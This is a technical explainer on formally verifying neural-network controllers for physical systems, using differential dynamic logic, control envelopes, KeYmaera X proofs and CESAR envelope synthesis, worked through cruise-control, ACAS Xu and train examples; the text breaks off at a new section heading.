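# Verifying neural-network controllers with differential dynamic logic and control envelopes

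## What has to be proved about a neural network that controls a physical system

A neural-network control system is a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a drug pump, in which a neural network repeatedly chooses the control actions. Sensors measure the system's state, the network turns the measurements into an action, and the system then moves under the laws of physics until the next decision. The movement changes the measurements, so every action affects the inputs of all later decisions. Engineers call this a control loop. Because it combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, it is also a hybrid system.

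ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a much-studied example. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a version in which neural networks choose an advisory once a second. Their inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft follows the advisory until the next decision, which is based on the two aircraft's new positions and headings.

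ACAS Xu originally used a table of scores for each manoeuvre in millions of situations, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a reduced table that still needed over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers, and trained a 2.4 MB network to approximate it. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most measures. Networks are also used because they can outperform hand-written controllers. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe a racing drone in which a network with three layers of 64 units commands the motors directly, 500 times a second. In April 2025, the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

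A controller can do well in many tests and still fail in a situation nobody tested. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random ACAS Xu encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically. The batches contained seven near mid-air collisions in total, so at least 93 batches had none. A systematic search backwards from the collision states nevertheless found a near mid-air collision with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. The fastest in the 150 million simulations was at 343 feet per second.

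### The car example

Adaptive cruise control is a common benchmark for this kind of proof, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it as their running example. A car follows another car along a single lane. The front car keeps a constant speed. Three quantities describe the situation:

- p, the distance between the cars;
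- v, the relative velocity, which is the rate at which p changes and is negative while the rear car is closing in;
- a, the relative acceleration, which is the rate at which v changes and which the network chooses.

In symbols, p′ = v and v′ = a. Safety means that p stays above zero. A positive a slows the approach, so it corresponds to the rear car braking. (The main formula in the paper has v′ = −a, but the conditions in its appendix only fit v′ = a.)

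Teuber and colleagues restrict the acceleration a to values from −100 to 100, p to values from 0 to 100, and v to values from −200 to 200. The strongest braking, B, is therefore 100. These are benchmark numbers. In metres and seconds, such braking would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity. The network must decide at least every T = 0.1 seconds. T does not limit the length of the trip.

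The controller in this example is a ReLU network, the type that verification tools handle most often. Such a network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b, and replaces every negative entry of the result by zero:

x_next = max(0, W·x + b)

The last layer usually leaves out the max. A controller with a single unit, a = max(0, −2v − p), shows the effect of the max. At p = 50 and v = −60, the expression −2v − p is 120 − 50 = 70, so the car brakes at 70. At p = 50 and v = −10, it is −30, so the output is 0 and the car coasts. The line p = −2v divides the input space into two regions, and the controller is linear in each.

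Larger networks work the same way but have many more regions. Each unit is either active or cut off at zero, so N units allow at most 2^N combinations. The smaller of the cruise-control networks that Teuber and colleagues trained has two layers of 64 units, and so at most 2^128 combinations. Most of these never occur, but too many do for anyone to judge the controller by looking at its weights.

### Safe for ten seconds and safe for an unlimited time

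Suppose a useless network always outputs a = 0. The car starts 100 behind the front car and closes in at a speed of 8. After ten seconds the distance is still 20, so "no crash within ten seconds" is true and provable. The cars collide after 12.5 seconds. With a longer time limit, the proof would fail for this network, but a car closing in slowly enough would still crash after that limit. As Teuber and colleagues put it, the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip.

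Safety proofs usually use induction, because no calculation can follow a trip of unlimited length step by step. The proof needs a condition on the state, called a loop invariant, that is true at the start, that every control cycle preserves, and that implies safety. Such a condition remains true after any number of cycles.

A better candidate than p > 0 requires the distance to be positive and at least as large as the braking distance, p ≥ v²/(2B). Positive distance alone is not enough, because a crash can become unavoidable before the cars collide. At p = 1 and v = −50, for example, full braking takes a distance of v²/(2B) = 2500/200 = 12.5. Whether a cycle preserves the stronger condition depends on what the neural network does in that cycle.

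### Three earlier strategies

Open-loop verification looks at the network alone. A tool either proves a statement about the network's inputs and outputs for all inputs in a given range or finds a counterexample. One of the standard statements about ACAS Xu is that the system commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These tools are the most mature in the field, but proving such a statement does not by itself rule out crashes. For example, a cruise-control network might provably brake at full strength whenever p is below 10 and the car is closing in, but coast everywhere else. From p = 50 and v = −50, a good driver could stop with plenty of room. This network starts braking with less than 10 left, needs 12.5 to stop, and crashes, even though the proven statement is true throughout. Most earlier work on ACAS Xu had concentrated on open-loop properties. When Bak and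 Tran added the motion of the aircraft, they found near mid-air collisions, usually within a minute of computing, although they had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Closed-loop reachability analyzes the network and the physics together. The tool starts from a set of initial states and computes, at each step, a set that contains every state the combined system can reach. If these sets never include an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the computation covers. The time limit is normally part of the problem statement. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define safety over a fixed number of time steps. The cruise-control benchmark in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis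 of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) tests whether the car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, which is 50 decisions at one every 0.1 seconds. Covering a longer period is difficult because the computed sets are slightly too large and, as Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert*, the errors compound from one step to the next. Akinwande and colleagues also still call scalability "the central obstacle" in September 2026. However, *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) gets past the time limit by using reachable sets over a short period to establish an invariant that covers all later time.

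A third group of researchers aims from the outset to prove safety for unlimited time, using barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that has one sign at the start and the opposite sign in every unsafe state, and whose value can never cross zero as the system moves. Finding such a function by hand is hard, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. They then have to prove that the trained function has these properties, which is another network verification problem, and generally a nonlinear one. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had scaled this proof beyond simple linear controllers for continuous-time systems. That may no longer be true, since the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists newer work on the problem, including a 2025 paper on scalable verification of neural control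 barrier functions.

### Dividing the proof in two

The braking example ended in a crash because somebody had chosen the wrong input-output statement to prove. With the right statement, an open-loop tool would have been enough to rule out the crash. VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes), a method by Teuber and colleagues, obtains the right statement from a proof about the physics.

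That proof is about a control envelope and does not mention the network. A control envelope is a controller that lists every permitted action in each state without choosing among them. For the car, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits coasting if the remaining distance after one more cycle would still exceed the braking distance, and it permits other values of a under a similar condition. The proof uses differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that mix decisions with differential equations, to show that every controller that chooses only permitted actions avoids a crash over any number of cycles.

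The remaining proof concerns only the network. It must show that the network's output is a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. A network verifier searches for a state where the output is not permitted. If no such state exists, the network is one of the controllers that the first proof covers, so the guarantee for unlimited time also applies to it.

At p = 50 and v = −60, the toy controller from above brakes at 70. One cycle later the distance is 44.35 and the relative velocity is −53, which requires a braking distance of about 14, so the action is safe. The state p = 0.1 and v = −4 also satisfies the invariant, since full braking needs a distance of only 0.08. But there the controller outputs 7.9, and the cars collide before the next decision. The verifier searches for states like this one, because a single one refutes the claim that the network stays within the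 envelope.

The two halves need different tools. The proof rules of dL can handle differential equations and unlimited repetition, but they were not designed for the thousands of weights in a network. Network verifiers can handle the weights but not the motion of the physical system. Splitting the proof also saves work, because only the second half has to be repeated after the network is retrained. But the statement derived from the physics contains squares such as v², and the standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a second component, Mosaic, to solve this problem.

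The proof can be divided in much the same way without differential dynamic logic, as Sirman and colleagues did for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. They used the proof assistant Rocq to show that the concentration in a simplified model of the patient never exceeds a safe ceiling if, at each dose, the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause on its own stays below that ceiling. The verifier Marabou then checks that the network's doses meet this condition. Because the condition is linear in the dose, they did not need anything like Mosaic.

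### Where the method comes from

VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, builds on earlier work by Mitsch and Platzer. Platzer published differential dynamic logic in 2008 and has developed it since. Researchers have used it to verify envelopes for real designs, including an aircraft collision avoidance system. In 2016 Mitsch and Platzer published ModelPlex, which turns a proven model into a formula for checking whether a given control decision was permitted. The formula was originally meant for monitoring a controller while it runs. VerSAILLE uses the same formula as input to a network verifier, before the controller is switched on.

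The method also fits a broader research programme set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In it, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for AI systems that come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. They note that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, when the aim is usually to verify outcomes. In the car example, the equations of motion are the world model, p > 0 is the specification, and the two proofs together serve as the verifier. Teuber has given a talk on the method in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly series on this programme. A car on a single lane is easy to model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers can write world models by hand for aircraft and car controllers, but perhaps not for systems that deal directly with people or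 the economy.

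## Modelling the system and proving the control envelope safe

The proof about the physics comes first because it produces the condition that the network must later satisfy. It starts from a model of the car, its controller and the passing of time. In differential dynamic logic (dL), this model is a hybrid program, written in a small programming language whose commands include differential equations.

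### Hybrid programs

A state gives every variable a real value, for example p = 50, v = −60 and a = 0. A run of a hybrid program leads from a starting state to a final state. The language has seven constructs:

| Construct | Effect | Use in the car example |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e | a := B, full braking |
| x := ∗ | sets x to any real number | a := ∗, any acceleration |
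| ?Q | continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run | ?(−B ≤ a ≤ B) |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | changes x along the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true | the motion between two decisions |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β | brake or coast |
| α; β | runs α, then β | decide, then move |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including zero | the whole trip |

The program does not determine which number x := ∗ assigns to x, which side of α ∪ β runs, how long a motion lasts or how many times a loop repeats. This nondeterminism lets one model cover many real systems. For example, a controller that runs every 0.03 seconds and one that runs every 0.1 seconds can both fit the same program.

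A test changes no variables and only discards runs that fail it. After a := ∗; ?(a ≥ 0), for example, a can be any nonnegative number, because the test discards every run that chose a negative one. Control envelopes rely heavily on this pattern of choosing any value and keeping it only if it meets a condition.

The formula Q written after a differential equation, called the evolution domain, also limits the runs. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018) defines a run of the equation as a solution that stays within the domain. The model stops following the equation at the edge of the domain, though nothing physical happens there. In the car model the domain is c ≤ T, where c is a clock, so each stretch of motion ends after at most T seconds.

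### Statements about all runs and about some run

dL extends ordinary logic over the real numbers with two operators. The formula [α]ψ is true in a state if ψ holds after every run of α from that state. The formula ⟨α⟩ψ is true if ψ holds after at least one run. Safety claims use the square brackets, and claims that a system can reach a goal use the angle brackets.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives the example of a particle that starts at (1, 0) and circles the origin. At each decision the controller picks a number u ≤ 0, and the particle then moves according to x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy. The particle stays on its circle if u is zero and spirals inwards if u is negative. All runs keep it within a distance of 1 from the origin, so this property is written with square brackets. Only some runs bring it within a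 distance of 1/2, since the controller might pick u = 0 every time, so that property is written with angle brackets.

A formula is valid if it is true in every state. Most safety claims have the form φ → [α]ψ, which means that if φ is true at the start, then ψ is true after every run of α. *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) explains that such a formula can hold even if α never finishes, because it only concerns the states in which α can stop. This restriction is mild for control systems, because a differential equation can stop after any amount of time and a loop after any number of rounds. Nearly every state along the way is therefore a possible final state, so a safety formula about the car also rules out a collision between two control decisions.

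The operators can also be nested. The formula [α]⟨β⟩ψ means that after every run of α, some run of β ends in a state where ψ holds. If α is normal driving and β is braking, this could express that the car can always still brake in time to avoid a crash.

### The cruise-control model

The safety claim for the car is

init → [(ctrl; c := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T})∗] p > 0

Each iteration of the loop is one control cycle. The controller ctrl chooses an acceleration, the clock resets to zero, and the cars move for at most T seconds. The loop may repeat any number of times, so the claim covers trips of any length.

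The controller is the control envelope. It offers three options, joined by ∪:

- full braking: a := B
- coasting: a := 0; ?(2B(p + Tv) > v²)
- free choice: a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ B ∧ E ∧ R)

E is a condition on the end of the cycle, and R concerns a change of direction during the cycle:

E: 2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) > (v + aT)²

R: −v > aT, or v > 0, or v² < 2ap

These conditions come from the appendix of Teuber and colleagues' paper. They apply to the equation v′ = a, so full braking is +B here, rather than −B as in the main text.

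The test for coasting requires p + Tv, the distance after T seconds without acceleration, to exceed the braking distance v²/(2B). Condition E makes the same comparison for an arbitrary acceleration a, using the distance and velocity that a would produce.

These tests have to account for the motion until the next cycle, because the controller cannot react sooner. Platzer calls such a system time-triggered and contrasts it with an event-triggered one, where the evolution domain ends the motion just before a critical event, such as the last moment for braking. An event-triggered controller is easier to verify because it never has to predict anything, but harder to build because a real controller would have to detect the event the moment it occurs. Engineers can first prove the event-triggered model safe and then show that every run of the time-triggered model is also a run of the event-triggered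 model.

### Reducing the trip to a single cycle

The loop rule of dL reduces the claim about any number of cycles to three obligations for a loop invariant J:

1. init → J: the invariant is true at the start.
2. J → [one control cycle] J: every cycle preserves it.
3. J → p > 0: it implies safety.

For the car, J is the condition 2Bp > v², together with the assumptions that B and T are positive. The inequality is equivalent to m > 0, where m = 2Bp − v² is the safety margin. The model uses the same condition for init, so the first obligation is trivial. The third obligation holds because v² is never negative, so 2Bp > v² implies 2Bp > 0, and dividing by 2B gives p > 0.

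Teuber and colleagues print a slightly weaker invariant, p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v², and also use it as the initial condition. The safety claim is then false when 2Bp = v². At p = 0.5 and v = −10, both 2Bp and v² are 100. Full braking reduces the relative velocity to zero in 0.1 seconds, when the distance is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. The cars touch, which violates p > 0. A sound prover would not accept this version, so the model they proved presumably differs from the printed one here. Replacing ≥ with > fixes this and excludes only the states exactly on the boundary.

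The invariant is stricter than it needs to be when the cars are moving apart, because squaring v removes its sign. At p = 1 and v = 50, the margin is 200 − 2500 = −2300, although the front car is pulling away and there is no immediate danger. The proof is still sound, but its guarantee does not cover a trip that starts in such a state.

### Proving one cycle

The second obligation contains all the physics. The proof breaks down the hybrid program using axioms that Platzer lists, each of which turns a formula about a program into an equivalent one about smaller programs. For a sequence, [α; β]ψ becomes [α][β]ψ. For a choice, [α ∪ β]ψ becomes [α]ψ ∧ [β]ψ, so each option of the envelope needs its own proof. The proof removes an assignment by substituting the new value for the variable. A test becomes an assumption, since [?Q]ψ is equivalent to Q → ψ.

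What remains is the differential equation. This one has a simple solution. After t seconds with constant a, the distance is p + vt + at²/2 and the relative velocity is v + at. Another axiom replaces the equation with this solution and the words "for all t", where the domain c ≤ T limits t to the range from 0 to T. For coasting, the result is

2Bp > v² ∧ 2B(p + Tv) > v² ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ T → 2B(p + vt) > v²

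This formula contains only polynomials over the real numbers, with no programs or differential equations, so an algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide whether it is true for all values of its variables. B and T remain symbols, so a single proof covers every positive braking strength and every cycle length. Teuber and colleagues fixed B = 100 and T = 0.1 only afterwards, to check the network.

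The argument is also short enough to do by hand. With p′ = v and v′ = a, the margin changes at the rate

m′ = 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a)

Under full braking, a = B, so the rate is zero and the margin stays constant for the whole cycle. If the margin was positive before the cycle, it stays positive.

For any other constant a, inserting the solution gives the margin after t seconds:

m(t) = m + t(B − a)(2v + at)

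When coasting, a = 0 and this becomes m + 2Bvt, which is linear in t. The invariant ensures that the margin is positive at the start of the cycle, and the test for coasting ensures that it is positive at the end, so it is positive throughout. With the benchmark numbers, 2BT = 20, so coasting for one cycle while closing in at speed 8 reduces the margin by 160. At p = 1 and v = −10, the margin is only 100, and coasting would reduce it by 200. The envelope therefore forbids coasting, which would make the cars touch after exactly one cycle.

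### A car that reverses direction within the cycle

For the free choice, a positive margin at both ends of the cycle does not rule out a collision in between. Suppose p = 0.03, v = −2 and the network brakes with a = 50. The margin at the start is 6 − 4 = 2. After 0.1 seconds, the distance is 0.03 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.08 and the relative velocity is −2 + 5 = 3, so the margin has grown to 16 − 9 = 7. But the distance had already reached zero after 0.02 seconds. In the equations, the rear car passed through the front car, came to a relative standstill on the other side and moved back out before the next decision.

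Condition R excludes this case. The margin changes at the rate m′ = 2v(B − a). Since a is at most B, the margin falls while the cars close in and rises while they move apart. Its lowest point is therefore at the start of the cycle, at the end, or when the relative velocity changes from negative to positive. E and the invariant already cover the start and the end.

If v + aT is negative, the car keeps closing in for the whole cycle, so the change of direction does not occur. This is the −v > aT part of condition R. If v is positive, the velocity can only change from moving apart to closing in, where the margin has a maximum. In the remaining case, the car reaches v = 0 during the cycle, at a distance of p − v²/(2a). The margin at that moment is 2B times this distance, which is positive exactly when v² < 2ap, the last part of R. In the example, v² is 4 and 2ap is 3, so the envelope rejects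 a = 50.

The formulas also give the exact set of permitted accelerations in any state. For B = 100 and T = 0.1:

| Distance p | Relative velocity v | Margin m | Permitted accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −60 | 6400 | −100 to 100 |
| 13 | −50 | 100 | above 89.0, up to 100 |
| 1 | −10 | 100 | above 38.2, up to 100 |
| 0.1 | −4 | 4 | above 80, up to 100 |
| 0.03 | −2 | 2 | above 66.7, up to 100 |

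In the last two states, R sets the limit. The margin is the same at distances 13 and 1, but the faster car loses it more quickly and has to brake much harder. With a large margin, the envelope permits full acceleration towards the front car for one cycle, because the car can still brake in time at the next decision.

The single-unit controller a = max(0, −2v − p) outputs 87 at p = 13 and v = −50, which is hard braking. One cycle later the cars are 8.44 apart, but the braking distance is 8.53, so no later action can prevent the crash. Checking each decision against the envelope reveals the error while there is still time to correct it.

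Within the invariant, the free choice already includes full braking, since a = B satisfies both E and R whenever m > 0. The separate braking option is still useful because it has no test, so the controller always has at least one action.

### Differential equations without a convenient solution

The car's equations have polynomial solutions, which is unusual. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and others have solutions that contain exponentials or sines. Platzer notes that the arithmetic resulting from such solutions is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide every formula of that kind.

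dL can avoid solving the equation by using a differential invariant. This is a property of the state whose preservation follows from the equation itself, because the equation gives the rate at which every variable changes. The simplest rule concerns an expression e that is zero at the start. If the rate of change of e is zero all along the motion, then e remains zero.

Full braking is an example. Let m₀ be the margin when the motion begins, and let e be m − m₀. Then e starts at zero, and its rate of change is 2Bv − 2vB, which is also zero. So the margin stays equal to m₀, and we can prove this without calculating the car's position after t seconds.

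There is a similar rule for inequalities. In Ishii's example the particle's position involves both exponentials and sines, but the squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate

2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy) = 2u(x² + y²)

Since u is at most zero, this rate is never positive, and the particle cannot leave the disk. The same reasoning would work for a car whose brakes deliver B plus some extra deceleration d ≥ 0, even if d varies in a complicated way and we have no formula for it. While the cars are closing in, the margin changes at the rate −2vd, which is never negative because v is negative.

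Platzer reports that dL's axioms can prove every true invariant of polynomial differential equations and disprove every false one, provided that the invariant is a formula of real arithmetic. This result applies to checking a proposed invariant. A person or program must still propose one that is strong enough to prove the safety claim.

### The division of work in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is an open-source theorem prover for dL. Its users have verified aircraft collision avoidance, obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and a train control model from the US Federal Railroad Administration.

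A proof in KeYmaera X starts from the complete safety claim and works backwards. The prover's small core represents the current stage as an object containing the conclusion and a list of open subgoals. As *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) describes, the user interface passes this object back to the core with a proof rule, and the core returns a new object with the next subgoals. The proof is finished when the list is empty. Users usually call tactics, which are small programs that apply many rules in a row, instead of applying the rules one at a time.

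Tactics can take apart the controller, solve simple differential equations and check differential invariants. When only real arithmetic remains, KeYmaera X passes the formula to Mathematica or the SMT solver Z3. For the cruise-control example, a person has to write the model and suggest the invariant 2Bp > v². Most of the remaining steps are the kind that tactics handle.

Fulton (2017) warns in the tutorial *KeYmaera X* that users must provide the model and sometimes help with the proof. No tool can fully automate the proof for every system, because the safety of hybrid systems is undecidable in general. Users most often need to help by finding invariants, although some methods generate invariants and even whole envelopes automatically.

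A recent proof by Ishii shows how much reworking the model of a more realistic vehicle can require. He studied the part of Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars, that steers a vehicle along a planned path. His first model described the car by its map position and heading, so the equations contained sines and cosines, which made the proof difficult. He then modelled the position (x, y) of the next target point relative to the car. This gave the polynomial equations x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx and v′ = a, where v is the car's speed, a is its acceleration and k is the curvature of its path. He also replaced the detailed control law with a free choice of any curvature and acceleration that pass certain tests.

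Even for this simpler model, Ishii had to supply the loop invariant, which combines several conditions on speed, distance and curvature. The tactic for differential invariants proved most of these conditions once he had split the proof into enough cases. The two conditions on whether the car still has room to reach the target speed also needed separate cases for accelerating and braking, followed by algebra. He based the model on earlier work but redid all the proofs from scratch, because the originals depended on tactics that newer releases of KeYmaera X lack.

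Ishii also proved that the car can reach its target, which a safety proof alone would not show. In the cruise-control model, a car that always brakes is safe but keeps falling further behind.

### Valid proofs about the wrong model

KeYmaera X checks whether the safety claim follows from the model. If the model is wrong, the claim can be valid but useless. This can happen when the model has too few runs. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) explains that a hybrid program can have many runs, one, or none. If it has none, every formula [α]ψ is true, because there is no final state in which ψ could fail.

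Suppose an engineer removes braking and the free choice from the envelope, leaving only coasting with its test. The coasting car from the earlier example, which starts 100 behind and closes in at speed 8, drives on until the distance is 1.12 or less. The test then fails and the controller has no other option, so the program has no further runs, and p > 0 is true in every state it reached. The safety claim is therefore valid for a controller that never brakes, even though the real car would keep moving after the test fails and crash.

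To rule this out, one can also prove J → ⟨ctrl⟩ true, which means that the controller has at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. This is immediate for the full envelope, since braking has no test. The later check of the network would also expose the mistake. The coasting envelope permits no action in some states that satisfy the invariant, and since a network always outputs some action, every network would fail the check in those states.

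Mistakes in the physical part of the model are more dangerous, because the proof about the network relies on the same physics. If the engineer forgets the command c := 0, the clock reaches T and is never reset, so the loop can still repeat but no more time can pass. The safety claim then covers only 0.1 seconds, although it appears to cover an unlimited trip. Adding p > 0 to the evolution domain has an even stronger effect, since the motion then stops just before every collision and any controller counts as "safe".

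Engineers sometimes remove runs on purpose. Teuber and colleagues add a test after the motion that keeps only states within the ranges for which they analyze the network, such as distances up to 100. They prove that the original safety result still holds, because the test only removes states. But the guarantee ends once the car falls more than 100 behind. Beyond that distance the network might do anything, including bringing the car back into range too fast to stop.

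The equations of motion can also be wrong, if only by a sign. In a consistent model with v′ = −a, full braking is a = −100, and the proof still succeeds. But if the real system follows v′ = a, the same command accelerates the car towards the one in front.

More often, the real system differs from the model only in some situations. At p = 13 and v = −50, full braking with B = 100 takes a distance of 12.5, so the state is safe, as proved. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 80, the car needs 15.6 and crashes. The model also assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed. If the front car brakes as hard as the rear one, the relative acceleration is zero and the cars collide after 0.26 seconds.

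## Finding an envelope when none has been proved

The cruise-control proof started from an existing envelope. For a new system, an engineer can take an envelope from a published dL model, derive one by hand, or use a program to synthesise one.

Using a published model takes the least work because its proof already exists. The benchmark set of the friendly competition for hybrid-systems provers is one source of such models. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes this set, which contains nonlinear systems, systems with symbolic parameters and hybrid games. In one of the three competition modes, the prover only has to check a finished proof script.

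A published model may leave out part of the physics. Kabra (2024), in *Verified Control Envelope Synthesis for Hybrid Systems*, reviewed earlier verified train models and found that they ignore at least two of four effects: the slope of the track, its curvature, resistance, and the time air pressure takes to travel along the brake pipes. A controller with a valid proof for level track can fail to stop on a downhill stretch.

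Deriving an envelope by hand lets the engineer include such effects. Kabra describes how she, Mitsch and Platzer did this for the US Federal Railroad Administration's freight-train model. They needed an upper bound on the distance a train covers if it accelerates for one more cycle and then brakes to a stop. This distance depends on the slope ahead, but the slope can change more within a cycle when the train is going faster. They first assumed the steepest permitted downhill slope, which gave a crude bound on the speed. That bound limits how far the train can travel in a cycle, and so how much the slope can change, which gave a better bound on the speed. Resistance also depends on the square of the speed, so the exact stopping distance can't be expressed in decidable arithmetic, and they used a polynomial approximation instead.

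Making and proving an envelope by hand takes many hours. Kabra warns that trying to prove a hand-made envelope will probably uncover a subtle bug, and that the engineer will then have to correct the conditions and restart the proof. Synthesis avoids most of this work, but only for systems the tools can handle.

### Why a narrow envelope rejects safe networks

A safe envelope can still be too restrictive to be useful for checking a network. For the cruise-control car, an envelope that permits only full braking is easy to prove safe, but any network that ever does anything else fails the check.

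The same problem can arise less obviously. Suppose an engineer replaces conditions E and R with a simpler rule that allows any acceleration if the car could still stop after a cycle of full acceleration towards the front car, and otherwise requires full braking. This envelope is also safe. At p = 13 and v = −50, a cycle of full acceleration would leave a distance of 7.5 and a braking distance of 18, so the rule requires a = 100. A network that brakes at 95 violates it. But after a cycle of braking at 95, the distance is 8.48 and the braking distance only 8.20, so the car can still stop. The original envelope permits every value above 89.0 in this state, including 95.

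A check can therefore fail because the envelope is too restrictive, in which case retraining the network would be the wrong response. This can't happen with the most permissive envelope possible, because every decision outside it can lead to a state from which no later controller could guarantee safety. Even then, the network might never reach a state where it would make such a decision.

The cruise-control envelope does well by this standard because it doesn't reject any safe action. Its invariant excludes some harmless states in which the cars are moving apart, but a trip that starts inside the invariant can't reach those states without crashing first, because the margin never falls while the cars move apart.

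### Control as a game between two players

To define the most permissive envelope, we need to describe the states from which some controller can keep the system safe. The dL formula [α]ψ is too strict because it requires every possible choice to be safe. Nesting dL's operators [α] and ⟨α⟩ can express that the controller makes a safe choice once, or any fixed number of times, but the number of decisions in a trip is not fixed.

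Differential game logic (dGL) extends dL with a second player. Some choices in the program belong to the controller and the others to its environment. A formula about one player is true in a state if that player has a winning strategy from there, meaning a way of choosing that succeeds whatever the opponent does. Papers on dGL call the players Angel and Demon but differ on which one is the controller, so "controller" and "environment" are clearer.

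In an example from *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024), a point sits at position x on a line. The controller sets its velocity to 1 or −1, and the environment then decides how long it moves. The controller wins if x is not zero at the end. It can win from any nonzero x by choosing 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. It cannot win from x = 0, because the environment can stop the motion at once. The corresponding dL formula, which requires x to be nonzero at the end of every run, is false in every state, because one of the two velocities always leads through zero.

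### CESAR: from a sketch to an envelope

CESAR (Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements) uses such games to synthesise envelopes. In one of its benchmarks, a train must stop before a point e on the track. The train has position p and speed v. It can accelerate at A or brake at −B, and at most T seconds pass between decisions.

The user supplies a sketch of the model with three blanks:

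assumptions ∧ (blank 1) → [(((?(blank 2); a := A) ∪ (?(blank 3); a := −B)); motion)∗] e − p > 0

The first blank is for the invariant, and the other two are for the conditions under which the train may accelerate or brake. The completed formula must be valid, and at least one action must be available in every state that satisfies the invariant. The second requirement excludes envelopes like the coasting-only one in the previous section.

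CESAR then proceeds in four steps.

**It characterises the best solution as a game.** In each cycle the controller chooses between accelerating and braking, and the environment decides how long the motion lasts (up to T) and whether another cycle follows. The best invariant is the set of states from which the controller can win this game. The best condition for an action is that it keeps the train in this set until the next decision. Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution is more permissive. They rank a solution with a larger invariant as more permissive, and use weaker action conditions to break ties. The formulas for the best solution are not yet usable, because evaluating them would mean solving a game of unlimited length.

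CESAR makes the game easier to solve by taking options away from the controller. If the controller can win with fewer options, it can also win with all of them, so this may make the invariant smaller than necessary but not unsafe. The simplest restriction forces the controller to choose one action and keep it forever. Repeating "brake" has the same effect as braking without interruption, so the game no longer needs a loop.

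**It calculates explicit formulas.** With the loop gone, symbolic execution and quantifier elimination turn the game into explicit formulas, much as in the proof of one cruise-control cycle. The invariant again requires more free distance than the braking distance:

e − p > v²/(2B)

The train may accelerate if this will still be true after a full cycle of acceleration:

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

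Braking is always allowed. For a train at speed 20 with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 2, the first formula requires more than 200 of free track and the second more than 261.5. If the free track is between these values, the train has to brake.

CESAR tests whether the invariant is optimal by analyzing the same game from the environment's side and computing the states from which the environment can force a violation. If these include every state outside the invariant, the invariant cannot be enlarged. For the train, the argument compares a copy that always brakes with one that may brake or accelerate. The braking copy is always at least as safe, so if braking cannot prevent a violation from a given state, no other sequence of choices can.

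### When one fallback action is not enough

Some systems can stay safe only by switching between actions. In another CESAR benchmark, a robot moves through a corridor of width 2R with a corner, and it can only move left or down at a constant speed V. From the upper part, it has to go left and then turn down into the vertical part, because a dead end lies beyond the corner. No single action is safe forever from the upper part, so the simplest restriction yields only the vertical part of the corridor.

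CESAR then allows the controller to switch once. The robot cannot choose exactly when to turn, since decisions can be T seconds apart and it can travel up to VT between them. If VT is less than 2R, at least one decision falls within the opening, and the upper part becomes safe as well. Otherwise the robot may overshoot the opening. Allowing a second switch adds no further states, which shows that more switches won't help either.

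CESAR solved all eight of its benchmarks, in 14 to 49 seconds each on a laptop, and KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Kabra and colleagues list six of the solutions as optimal, although they tested optimality by hand. The other two benchmarks, a parachutist and a robot that drives in curves, have differential equations that CESAR could not solve exactly, so it approximated them with differential invariants. This keeps the envelope safe but may make it narrower than necessary.

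CESAR's template is the more serious restriction for neural networks. The user lists a finite number of actions, and the test for each one comes before the action, so it cannot depend on a value the controller chooses as part of the action. But a cruise-control network can output any acceleration between −100 and 100, and its envelope needs a condition on the chosen value.

### Subvalue maps

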